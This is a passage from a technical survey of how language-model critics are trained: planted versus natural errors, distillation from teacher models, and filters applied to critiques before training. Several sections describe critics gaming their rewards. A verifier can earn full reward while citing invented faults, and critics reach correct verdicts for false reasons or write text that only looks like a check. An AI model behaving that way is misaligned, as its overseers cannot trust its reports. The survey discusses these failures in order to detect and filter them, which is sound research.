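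By other measures, the accidental bugs were less realistic. The changes that introduced them added 416 lines on average and touched 4.2 files, compared with 12 lines and 1.3 files for deliberate bugs, and 6 lines and 1.2 files for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. Claude fixed 41.4% of the accidental bugs, 54.6% of the deliberate ones and 70.8% of the real ones. A critique also needs to identify which of several hundred new lines caused the failure, and a failing test shows only that something is wrong.

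Sonwane and colleagues then trained models to repair bugs. They started with a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 5,600 successful repairs and solved 49.87% of SWE-bench Verified. Further training on 1,200 repairs of accidental bugs raised its score to 51.93%, a gain of about 10 of the 500 problems, while training on the same number of repairs of deliberate bugs did not change it. In a 14-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning on the accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.13% to 40.40%.

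This is weak support for accidental errors, and it concerns bug-fixing models, not critics. The method also produces less data as models improve. Sonwane and colleagues point out that a strong enough agent may stop introducing bugs when it adds features, and they suggest having the weaker model being trained make the mistakes instead.

### When the planted errors match the real ones

Carefully written rules can plant the right types of error and still not produce realistic errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues tested this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles. They first studied the multiplication mistakes such models make, such as dropping a carried 1, and wrote rules to reproduce them.

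For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, the team generated 10,000 planted errors at the same step. For every model, at least 95% of the natural errors had an exact match among the planted ones.

In training, 20% of the solutions contained planted errors. The phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each one. The models learned to catch planted errors, but this often failed to carry over:

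| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Correction was less reliable on natural errors than on planted ones, even where recognition held up best. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted multiplication errors but 40% of natural ones. When a model recognized an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

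This repetition suggests that the model assigns planted errors a low probability because the rules put them at random steps, including many that it would have gotten right. A natural error occurs where the model assigns the wrong step a high probability. A planted error and a natural one can therefore have identical wording but differ in how easily that model detects them.

The problem should be worst for a model that checks its own work. A critic that reviews another model's answers may not share that model's weaknesses, so these results apply only partly to critics. The results also come from very small models and simple tasks.

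### Two comparisons with opposite results

Two studies trained critics on planted errors and on errors that another model had labeled, then tested both on natural errors. Both report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A critic with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 55%. But a useless critic can still get a fairly high F1. If half the test cases contain errors, a critic that reports an error in every case has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7%.

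Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, studied answers that cite the wrong value from a table or leave out a row. In one example, a model misread the Soviet Union's seven gold medals as silver and named it, instead of Sweden, as the country with the most silver medals. The team planted errors by swapping a value with another from the same row or column, deleting a row from the table, or removing an item from a list in the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labeled the natural errors in Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of questions about tables.

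OS-Oracle compared its planted errors with actions that GPT-4o labeled as wrong. Each critic was trained on 50,000 wrong actions of one kind, either planted or labeled by GPT-4o, and on the same 50,000 correct actions as the other critics.

| | Yang and colleagues | OS-Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 3,600 parts of answers from three models | 738 actions proposed by one model |
| Who labeled the test | Sonnet 3.7, which saw the correct answers | People |
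| Before training | F1 69.51% | F1 66.23%, accuracy 58.27% |
| Trained on errors a model had labeled | F1 78.16% | F1 67.33%, accuracy 55.42% |
| Trained on planted errors | Gains mainly on the same model or question set; losses on financial tables and on Llama4-Scout's answers | F1 69.37%, accuracy 60.03% |

Both tests are balanced, so a critic that always gives the positive verdict would have an F1 of 66.7%. Several of these scores are close to that, so accuracy is the better measure for OS-Oracle. On that test, the critic trained on planted errors judged 34 more actions correctly than the one trained on GPT-4o's labels, but only 13 more than the untrained model.

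The split is most likely due to label quality. GPT-4o judged only 62.2% of the actions in the OS-Oracle test correctly. If it was as unreliable when labeling training data, many of the actions it labeled wrong were correct, and the critic learned from false labels. Checking a value against a table is easier. Sonnet 3.7 did this with the correct answer in view, and three annotators who reviewed 100 of its verdicts agreed with 92.67% of them on average. So OS-Oracle mainly shows that planted errors with reliable labels are better than supposed errors with unreliable ones.

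The table-reading study has a bias in the other direction. Sonnet 3.7 labeled both the natural training errors and the test, so learning to imitate Sonnet's judgments could raise a critic's score and inflate the 78.16%. This bias can't explain why training on planted errors made the critic worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on Llama4-Scout's answers, since the untrained model had not learned from Sonnet either.

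Yang and colleagues suspect that this critic learned quirks of the planted data. Their filter may have contributed, because it kept a planted error only if the error changed the final answer when Qwen3-8B tried the question again. When Qwen3-8B misread a table on its own, its final answer was still correct 46.89% of the time, so the filter removed the kind of harmless error that makes up nearly half of the natural cases.

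The two studies also differed in the range of their data. The OS-Oracle team planted errors in seven datasets covering phones, websites and desktop computers, and took much of its test data from held-out parts of the same or related datasets. Yang and colleagues planted errors in one set of questions and tested on that set and two others. Training a critic on natural errors that people had labeled would separate the effect of realistic errors from the effect of accurate labels, but neither study did this.

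### Testing on natural errors

Developers of bug detectors faced this problem before language models were widely used for the task. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors that scored above 90% on planted bugs, but on real software, less than 10% of their warnings were correct. Part of that drop may be due to how rare bugs are in working code. Training first on planted bugs and then on a smaller set of real ones gave much better results.

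A developer who tests only on planted errors would not notice such a failure. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows this with image classifiers, some of which did well on synthetic images and poorly on real ones. Choosing among classifiers by their synthetic scores could not reveal the problem, although error on synthetic images and error on real images tended to rise and fall together.

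A practical way to check whether planted errors resemble natural ones is to train a model on planted errors, test it on both kinds, and report precision and recall for each. The natural errors should come from several models, because models can differ in the errors they make. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) built filters that recognize one model's typical errors and applied them to other models. The filters worked well for summaries, where every model tended to leak names, but poorly for descriptions of molecules and for a specialized programming language.

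The score on planted errors is still worth reporting, because a natural test set, like CriticGPT's, leaves out the errors that nobody has found.

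## Having stronger models write the critiques

With natural errors, the critic has to find the mistake before writing the critique. Since 2023, many developers have had a stronger model, the teacher, do both, and then trained a smaller open model, the student, on the teacher's critiques. They call this distillation. Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) developed *Prometheus* partly to avoid the cost of evaluating models with GPT-4, which they estimated could exceed $2,000 for models of four sizes on 1,000 test cases. They also objected that OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time, which made results hard to reproduce.

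### What the training rewards

Developers first collect questions x and answers y of mixed quality, usually from several models. They prompt the teacher for a critique c in a fixed layout, such as a list of flaws followed by a score, and discard critiques that fail a check. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the remaining critiques more probable, token by token:

log p(c | x, y) = Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

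Every token of the critique counts equally in this sum, including the few that name the actual mistake. GPT-4's critiques in UltraFeedback, one of the first large datasets, average 143 tokens. A student can therefore raise the sum a good deal by learning the teacher's layout, tone and usual complaints, without getting better at finding errors.

### Three critics from 2023

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) built its dataset by having 17 models answer 63,967 prompts, with four models answering each prompt. GPT-4, instructed to act as a tutor, critiqued each of the 255,864 answers. Training LLaMA2-13B on these critiques produced UltraCM. When GPT-4 rated critiques from 1 to 7, UltraCM's averaged 5.92, compared with 6.17 for ChatGPT's and 5.03 for those from the ordinary chat version of LLaMA2-13B.

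But GPT-4 was rating imitations of its own writing. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later compared the scores that critics and people gave to answers. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.61 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for UltraCM.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) used far less data to train Auto-J in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*. They had GPT-4 write 3,436 comparisons of two answers and 960 critiques of single answers, guided by 332 hand-written criteria for 58 kinds of task. They dropped comparisons in which GPT-4 disagreed with an existing human label. For single answers, GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then merged them. The researchers left the criteria out of the student's input, because early versions that received them often just paraphrased them.

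Auto-J agreed with people's choice between two answers 55.0% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 29.8% for the student model before training. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Yet human raters preferred Auto-J's critiques of single answers to GPT-4's. GPT-4 did too, which Li and colleagues suggest may be because Auto-J's critiques had a clearer structure.

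One of the paper's showcase critiques has that structure but is still flawed. Auto-J's critique of an answer on how to grill salmon includes the objection that the answer lacks detail on how to tell when the fish is done, even though the answer explains that it should flake easily with a fork. The critique also recommends that the recipe cite credible sources.

For Prometheus, GPT-4 wrote the answers as well as the critiques. Kim and colleagues had it produce 1,000 scoring rubrics and 20,000 instructions. For each instruction, it wrote five answers, one meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, for a total of 100,000 answers with feedback. The student model, Llama-2-Chat-13B, also received a reference answer that would earn a 5. On 45 test cases, its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882.

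That test was small and contained no mathematics or code. On three other sets of questions, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of only about 0.47 with GPT-4's, while GPT-4's scores had a correlation of between 0.84 and 0.95 with its own repeated scores. People preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in about 59% of comparisons. They most often faulted GPT-4 for being too general and Prometheus for being too critical.

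Results from Auto-J and Prometheus differ on whether training a model to write critiques improves its judgments. A version of Auto-J trained to output only its choice agreed with people as often as the full version. Removing the written feedback from the training of a smaller version of Prometheus lowered its correlation from 0.860 to 0.668 on test data made in the same way as the training data. The benefit of the feedback was much smaller on Vicuna Bench, a separate set of questions, where removing it lowered the correlation only from 0.457 to 0.413.

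### Which answers to critique, and whether to supply the right one

If most of the training answers are bad, a critic can learn to object to everything. To prevent this, Prometheus's data contains 20,000 answers at each score. But GPT-4 wrote the weak answers on request, so they may be as unrealistic as other planted errors. Cui and colleagues relied on natural variation among models instead. They included several sizes of the same model family so that a student couldn't judge an answer by its writing style. Lan and colleagues found that training on a mixture of low-, medium- and high-quality answers produced better critics than training on any one level alone.

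Choosing the reference answer is harder. A critic given the right answer only has to compare the response with it, not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues left the reference out of training and testing, the smaller Prometheus model's correlation fell from 0.860 to 0.642, the largest drop from any change they made to its training data.

In ordinary use, though, there is often no reference answer. One compromise is to show the reference only to the teacher. This makes the teacher's critiques more accurate, but the student must then reproduce conclusions based on information it never sees. If it can't work out the answer itself, it may learn to claim errors it hasn't found. Omitting the reference altogether also causes problems. *CritiqueLLM* reports that critics trained on GPT-4's directly prompted judgments wrote uninformative critiques, especially when they had no reference. Its solution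 starts with critiques written using a stand-in reference.

### Four teachers instead of one

When a single teacher model writes the critiques, its mistakes end up in the training data. Lan and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Shanghai AI Laboratory built MultiCritique, a pipeline that compares critiques from several teachers to catch some of these mistakes.

They collected 10,700 questions and had eleven models answer them. A reward model picked a poor, a middling and a good answer to each question, giving 32,100 question-answer pairs. Before any critiques were written, GPT-4 wrote a description of the task, a set of criteria and a reference answer. For mathematics and code, they left out the reference answer because it made the critiques too similar.

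The critiques then went through three stages:

1. GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B each critiqued the answer separately. Each critique was a list of units, and each unit gave one flaw's location, description, suggested fix, type and severity. The models did not discuss the answer, because in early trials they were too easily swayed by one another.
2. GPT-4 read all four lists and sorted every unit into one of seven quality categories. People had defined these and given each a penalty from 1 to 5 according to how bad that kind of mistake is in a critique.
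3. GPT-4 merged the sound units into one critique, corrected or dropped the rest, and added an overall description and a score.

The student, InternLM2-7B, learned to write the task description, criteria and reference answer before the merged critique. It therefore had to attempt its own reference answer, at least outside mathematics and code.

The team also used the penalties to create preference data for reinforcement learning. They added up the penalties in each teacher's critique and counted the merged critique as zero. When two critiques' totals differed by more than 5, they formed a preference pair, with the lower-scoring critique as the better one.

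GPT-4's sorting could be wrong, so the team tested each pair of critiques. Four small models each revised the answer eight times with each critique. The team kept the pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average, as judged by a reward model or, in mathematics, by the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on the 19,700 remaining pairs and used its scores to train the critic with PPO.

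Lan and colleagues compared datasets by training the same student model on each one with supervised fine-tuning alone. CriticBench tests verdicts on reasoning problems. For CriticEval's critique score, GPT-4 rates critiques from 1 to 10, using human-annotated critiques for comparison.

| Training data | Approximate size | Verdicts, F1 on CriticBench | Critique score on CriticEval |
|---|---|---|---|
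| None | – | 24.71% | 3.73 |
| Auto-J | 4,400 | 67.76% | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 256,000 | 58.67% | 4.42 |
| Prometheus | 100,000 | 49.76% | 2.54 |
| MultiCritique | 32,100 | 75.15% | 5.71 |

Auto-J's small dataset greatly improved the student's verdicts but not its written critiques. The Prometheus result is partly unfair because the student had to write the rubric and reference that Prometheus normally receives. The starting model also matters, since Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 70.71% on CriticBench with no critic training, higher than this student scored after training on any of the three older datasets.

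Reinforcement learning raised MultiCritique's critique score to 6.07 and its F1 to 75.66%, compared with 7.90 and 78.75% for GPT-4. Without the revision check on the preference pairs, reinforcement learning lowered the critique score well below its starting value, to 4.84.

Merging critiques from several teachers worked only slightly better than using GPT-4 alone. In a separate comparison, students trained on one teacher's critiques scored from 4.84 with InternLM2-20B to 5.07 with GPT-4, while those trained on the merged critiques scored 5.17. Students trained on UltraFeedback scored 4.42, although GPT-4 wrote that dataset too. Much of the improvement over UltraFeedback must therefore come from other parts of the recipe, such as the preparatory material and the choice of questions and answers.

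Removing all the preparatory material lowered the critique score from 5.71 to 5.12. Removing only the references lowered it to 5.21, and the success rate of revisions in mathematics and code fell from 19.33% to 16.42%. The drop in success rate is odd because the training data had no references for those subjects. Lan and colleagues consider the revision scores for these subjects unstable.

Using several teachers helps most when they make different mistakes and an independent check can settle their disagreements. In MultiCritique, GPT-4 was one of the teachers, but it also judged the other teachers, did the editing and served as one of the graders, so an error it missed could pass through every stage.

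### Critiques of every step

A single critique of the whole answer suits an essay or an email, where quality depends on the whole text. In a mathematical solution, one false step can invalidate everything after it, and a teacher model asked to review the whole solution tends to check the steps superficially. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Qwen2.5-72B to critique one step per prompt. This takes many more calls to the teacher model, but the verdict on each step can be compared with a label.

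The solutions and labels came from PRM800K. For each step up to the first error, the teacher wrote an initial critique, then a second one that tried another method or looked for flaws in the first. The team kept a solution only if the verdict in the second critique matched the human label at every one of these steps, and the teacher merged the two critiques of each step into one. In its first critiques, the teacher had missed about 14% of the wrong steps in the final data, so the student could learn from examples in which the teacher corrected its own mistake.

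The final set had about 4,500 solution critiques. Going by the team's counts, roughly nine in ten of these solutions contained an error, yet about 85% of the individual steps were correct, because several correct steps come before the bad one. Step-by-step critiques therefore include many examples of approval even when most of the solutions are wrong.

The student model was Qwen2.5-7B. Its F1 score on six test sets is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often it identifies the first wrong step in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a correct one.

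| Critic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 34.1 |
| Student after supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 |
| Teacher, Qwen2.5-72B | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 |
| Student after reinforcement learning on human labels | 67.1 |

After distillation, the student matched overall the performance of a teacher ten times its size. It did better than the teacher on MATH, the source of PRM800K's problems, but much worse on the easier GSM8K, where it scored 59.2 to the teacher's 72.2. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as teaching the format of a careful critique. The student outperformed the teacher overall only after training that rewarded correct verdicts.

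Even the final critic can write a thorough critique that is wrong. In the paper's opening example, four consecutive even numbers starting with x add up to a perfect square, so 4x + 12 = y². The solution claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The critic works through the algebra at length, sets y = 2k, gets x = k² − 3, and rejects the claim as too strong. But x is even, so k must be odd, and then both numbers are divisible by 4. (With 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, they are 4 and 8.) The claim is therefore true, though the solution could be faulted for not proving it. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the final verdict, so the critic was not penalized for a false reason when its verdict matched the label.

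### Open critics with newer teachers

By 2026 the teachers were much stronger. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write critiques of answers to reasoning problems. For each answer, GPT-5 wrote a set of criteria, and for each criterion it gave a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested change and a revised answer. Where the answers to a question did not cover the full range of scores, GPT-5 wrote more answers to fill the gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the same answers independently, and the team kept only examples on which all three models agreed. CriticGen uses the extra teachers to check GPT-5's critiques without changing them, whereas MultiCritique combines critiques from several teachers.

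Du and colleagues trained the critic on about 1.18 million examples. The strongest student, Qwen3.5-9B, gave scores that correlated at 0.956 with the reference scores, compared with 0.834 before training and 0.921 for GPT-5. The reference scores were GPT-5's own, filtered for agreement, so the student's lead over its teacher mostly shows how well it learned this particular scale. Its revisions improved 73% of answers, but GPT-5 also judged those improvements. Du and colleagues compared the critic with general-purpose models, not with other trained critics, so it may not be the strongest open critic of 2026.

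ProcessBench is a more independent test because people marked the errors in it. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that its FARE-8B model beat StepWiser-7B, a specialized step-level critic trained with reinforcement learning, by 1.6 points on ProcessBench and was the best small critic of its kind at the time.

### What passes from teacher to student

Student models easily learn the form of their teacher's critiques. People preferred the critiques of Auto-J and Prometheus to GPT-4's, although both students did worse than GPT-4 on most of the judging tests. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) separates form from substance more directly. It trained a small critic to guide coding agents, and the critic largely agreed with its teacher about the kind of error an agent had made, with an F1 of 0.74 overall and 0.91 for needless repetition. But a judge from a different model family rated the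 critic's advice both correct and specific much less often than the teacher's.

A natural explanation is that a critic can only explain errors in problems it could solve. The drop in Prometheus's scores without reference answers fits this. So does a result from the DeepCritic tests, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but not specifically trained as a critic, scored 63.4, compared with 54.1 for the student trained on critiques. Although instructed to stop at the first error, the Qwen model often went on to solve the problem.

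However, solving ability isn't enough to make a model a good critic. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized version, scored only 20.0 on the same tests, below the general model's 34.1. A critic also doesn't have to be a better solver than the model it corrects. Feedback from the 7-billion-parameter DeepCritic raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 77% to 82%. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a training method in which a weaker model critiques a stronger one's answers, and the stronger one learns to answer as if it had read the useful critiques.

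Smaller models may also have some of the skill they seem to lack, but use it unreliably. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models, but up to about 25% less consistent when judging the same proof again. Better prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If prompts can do that, fine-tuning on a few thousand good critiques might too, which would explain how DeepCritic's student gained 20 points from so little data.

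Having a stronger model write the critiques still helps. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a student trained on critiques written by DeepSeek-R1 became a better critic than one trained on its own critiques. But the format of the critiques has to suit the student. A model that reasons at length got worse when it was trained on short critiques.

Each of these comparisons changes the model, the teacher or the reference answer, but it also changes several other things. A cleaner test would be to take one distilled critic, sort the test problems by whether it can solve them on its own, and compare how many real errors it finds in each group.

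## Checking critiques before training on them

Even a strong teacher model writes many faulty critiques. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o critique 50,000 answers to questions from educational websites, then checked 50 of the critiques by hand and found about 20% inaccurate. The faults included marking correct steps as wrong, missing errors, and giving imprecise explanations. In one case, GPT-4o restated an answer's argument, advised the student to clarify it, and judged the answer wrong.

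With a sample of only 50, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. If it is 20%, about 10,000 of the 50,000 critiques contain a fault. Wang, Yue and Chen trained on the critiques anyway and suggested automatic checking as future work.

### A critique that approves a wrong answer

In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models on critiques of many solutions to a single problem, and the models got much better at mathematics. But the sample critique in the paper's appendix contains a plain arithmetic error.

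The problem concerns wind on a sail. The pressure P is proportional to the sail's area A and to the cube of the wind's velocity V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The question is what velocity produces a pressure of 32 pounds on 4 square feet:

k = 4 / (2 × 8³) = 1/256

32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³

V³ = 2048, so V ≈ 12.70

The solution is correct until the last step, where it gives the cube root of 2048 as 12. The teacher's critique approves every step, including that one. It then substitutes 12 into the formula, which is a good way to test the answer, but gets the result wrong:

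- The critique has (1/256) × 4 × 1728 = 32.
- The correct result is 6912/256 = 27.

The critique calls the solution "completely correct" and ends with the verdict "right". A student trained on this example learns to write text that looks like a check and to fill in the expected result.

Wang, Nie and colleagues had ten models write 100 solutions to one problem and seven teachers critique each solution, producing 700 critiques. They removed 43, then dropped the longest and shortest and sampled the rest down to 600. They describe the 43 only as "incorrect or inconsistent", and in the conference version they mention filtering for quality and consistency. They give no criterion or reference answer in either version.

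The problem had already appeared in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gives the dataset's recorded answer as 12.8 and notes that 12.7 would be more precise. A strict comparison with either number would have marked 12 as wrong and removed the critique that approved it, so the filter must have worked some other way.

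Strict matching to 12.8 would instead have discarded critiques that approved the better answer, 12.7, and kept critiques that rejected it. When Wang, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from a small untrained Qwen model, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% were 12.8. The imprecise reference answer did little harm when they used the problem for reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 74.8% of 500 competition problems when the reward required 12.8, and 73.4% when it required 12.7.

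### How a correct verdict can hide false reasoning

A good answer key would expose the sail critique because its verdict is wrong. A critique that reaches the correct verdict for a false reason is harder to catch. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) explains why this happens more often with critiques than with solutions. A solver rarely gets the right final answer after making a mistake, but a critic that guesses between "right" and "wrong" is correct half the time.

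Suppose a critic reviews 100 wrong answers, finds the real error in 60, and guesses the verdict for the other 40. About 20 of those guesses will correctly label the answer wrong. A filter that checks only the verdict will therefore keep about 80 critiques, a quarter of which give a false reason.

A critic that can see a correct solution can reach the right verdict just by comparing answers. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found critiques that approved every intermediate step and then declared the last one incorrect because the answer differed from the reference. These critiques contained nothing useful about the mistake.

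A critique can locate an error correctly and still give the wrong correction. In another of their examples, a critic marked the same step of a counting problem as human annotators had, but then changed the number of handshakes to 22, when the correct answer was 12.

### Matching the verdict to a known answer

The easiest filter to run compares a critique's verdict with an answer key. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* applies it to a model's critiques of its own answers, keeping a training example only if the critique is right about whether the answer is correct. This removes critiques with wrong verdicts, but keeps those that reach the right verdict by a lucky guess or for false reasons.

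Removing critiques whose verdicts disagree with the answer key discards some good ones. If a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, this filter removes a critique that identifies the fault and ends with "incorrect".

The answer key may itself be wrong. Tang and colleagues needed answers to hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems whose published solutions were unreliable. They had a model solve the problems using code and kept the answers that a reward model scored highly. When they checked 100 by hand, about 85% were right.

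Some developers help the critique writer reach the correct verdict. *Double-Checker* (2025) uses one prompt for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and *Critique to Verify* shows the writer a correct solution, which allows a small model to write the critiques. This should produce fewer wrong verdicts, but it makes verdict matching a much weaker test, because the writer can give the correct verdict without having found the error.

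### Testing whether the critique leads to a correct answer

A stronger filter gives the critique to a solver and checks whether the revised answer is right. This requires generating at least one more solution per critique. It rejects many critiques that verdict matching would accept, since a solver that follows a false explanation will often reach a wrong answer.

However, the solver may succeed without the critique's help. If it gets the problem right in half of its fresh attempts, a useless critique will pass about half the time. Requiring four successful revisions out of four lowers that to about 6%. But if the solver is right 95% of the time, a useless critique still passes all four tests 81% of the time. The filter therefore does a poor job of removing useless critiques of easy problems. On very hard problems, it instead rejects accurate critiques that the solver is too weak to use.

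*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* estimates a critique's quality from the number of successful revisions and uses the result as a reward. More revisions make the estimate more accurate but require more compute. Comparing the success rate with that of revisions made without a critique would show how much the critique contributed.

A critique can also pass a check because it contains the correct answer. Wang, Nie and colleagues told their teacher models to include the correct solution whenever the student's was wrong. A solver could copy that solution and ignore a false explanation above it.

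*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* requires a critique to lead to a correct revision and to be relevant and useful as guidance according to a rubric. Checking only whether the revision is correct could let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement.

### SCRIT: a model that validates its own corrections

Tang and colleagues used a variation of this filter to build a large dataset. Their system, SCRIT, uses one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write and check the critiques, then trains the same model on them.

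They collected solutions from seven other models and kept only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution. This left 665,000 solutions, half of them correct. For each one, the model received a different solution to the same problem, known to have the right final answer, and worked through four stages:

1. It analyzed the reference solution, noting the key concepts and likely pitfalls.
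2. It critiqued the other solution step by step, stopping at the first error.
3. It gave a verdict and the number of the first wrong step, if there was one.
4. It wrote a correction that kept the steps before the error and replaced the rest.

The reference was there to stop the model from approving wrong solutions, which it often did when it had nothing to compare them with.

In the validation step, the same model read the correction without the reference and judged whether it was completely correct. 342,000 critiques (51.4%) passed. Critiques for easy problems passed far more often. The pass rate was 91.8% for GSM8K's school problems, 27.1% for olympiad problems, and 15.5% for problems to which the seven solvers had given seven different answers.

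That may not be a bad thing. In a separate test, the critic got better at finding errors when trained on problems where the solvers' answers varied less, and worse when trained on problems where they varied more. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model writes more reliable critiques on simpler problems.

They trained the model on 170,000 of the validated critiques, split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions and without the references. The table compares this with smaller training runs. The first score is how often the critic's correction reached the right answer. The F1 score measures how well the critic identified the first wrong step, and also requires a valid correction.

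| Training data | Correction accuracy | Error-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| 10,000 critiques, not validated | 56.0% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 critiques, validated | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| 170,000 critiques, validated | 58.3% | 45.1% |

With 10,000 examples, validating the data made little difference to corrections, but the critic got better at finding errors only when trained on validated data. Without validation, its F1 was slightly below the untrained model's.

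The reference solutions mattered too. A critic trained on critiques written without them leveled off at about 55.1% and 38.7%. Tang and colleagues also had the model plant errors in correct solutions and critique the results. Training on a large amount of this data lowered correction accuracy to 49.0%, below the untrained model's accuracy. They blame the planted errors, which were simple and repetitive.

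SCRIT's validation can miss two kinds of fault. First, the model may misidentify the error and still produce a valid correction, because it has already read a correct solution. A separate solver working only from the critique would be a better test. Second, any mistake the model makes consistently could appear in a correction and pass the check, because validation relies on the model's unaided judgment, which Tang and colleagues had found too lenient for writing critiques.

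### Running code

A computer can check some claims in a critique. With very little compute, a script that evaluates each equation would find that 1728 × 4 / 256 is 27 and reject the critique of the sail problem. It would not detect a wrong formula if the critique calculated the result correctly.

Developers can check a critique of a computer program by applying its suggested fix and rerunning the failed test. The failure alone doesn't show that the critique describes the right bug. In the CriticGPT example, replacing the shared list with separate ones would make the test pass, which supports the critique's explanation. But tests can't settle complaints about style or vague risks, so a critique that identifies the real bug could still contain several hallucinated problems.

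### Requiring agreement between models

When there is no answer key and no code to run, developers can use several models and keep the critiques on which the models agree. CriticGen, for example, kept only answers that three models had scored alike. Each additional model requires more compute.

*IF-CRITIC* (2025) applies this to critiques of whether an answer follows its instructions. DeepSeek-R1 divides each instruction into a checklist of constraints and writes several critiques of the answer. Other checks follow:

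- Different models verify the critiques, and a critique that fails any model's check on any aspect is out. This removed 11.3% of the data.
- For each constraint, the pipeline selects the judgment that the remaining critiques support most consistently. It drops the constraint if confidence in that judgment is below 0.75.

The researchers then read 70 of the final critiques left after filtering, which covered 353 constraints. They found 96.03% of the judgments and 92.35% of the explanations completely correct. That leaves 14 faulty judgments and 27 faulty explanations, so at least 13 constraints had a correct judgment with a faulty explanation. These faults, which checking the judgments alone would miss, were about as common as faulty judgments.

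Agreement between models is weak evidence that a critique is correct when the models tend to make the same mistake. Filtering by agreement can also remove the best critique if only one model has noticed a subtle error.

### Having a second model check the critique

Another approach is to have a model check the critique itself. *EnGRICH* (2026) gives a second model a list of points the critique should make. One such point is that an answer gives 3009.6 where 50 × 4.18 × 12 is 2508. The second model, which is not trained further, labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. This catches omissions and contradictions, but the instructions limit the check to the supplied points, so a hallucinated problem unrelated to them would go unnoticed.

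In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) focused on faults that critics hallucinate. They wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. They first trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's faults and score the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

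The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and paid for expert scores on a random sample of them. In reinforcement learning, the verifier earned more the closer its score s′ was to the expert score s:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has the same loophole as DeepCritic's. A verifier earns the full reward for a correct score even if it cites a gap that does not exist.

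To close it, experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its own rating, called R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward, along with a check that the output follows the required format:

reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

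An analysis with a correct score and an invented gap now gets no reward if the meta-verifier rates it 0. After this change, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. We would expect this result if some correct scores had previously come with false reasons. But the meta-verifier supplied these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

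The two models also replaced people in labeling new proofs:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier examines each analysis that reports a fault, again several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given to the proof, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives checking, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

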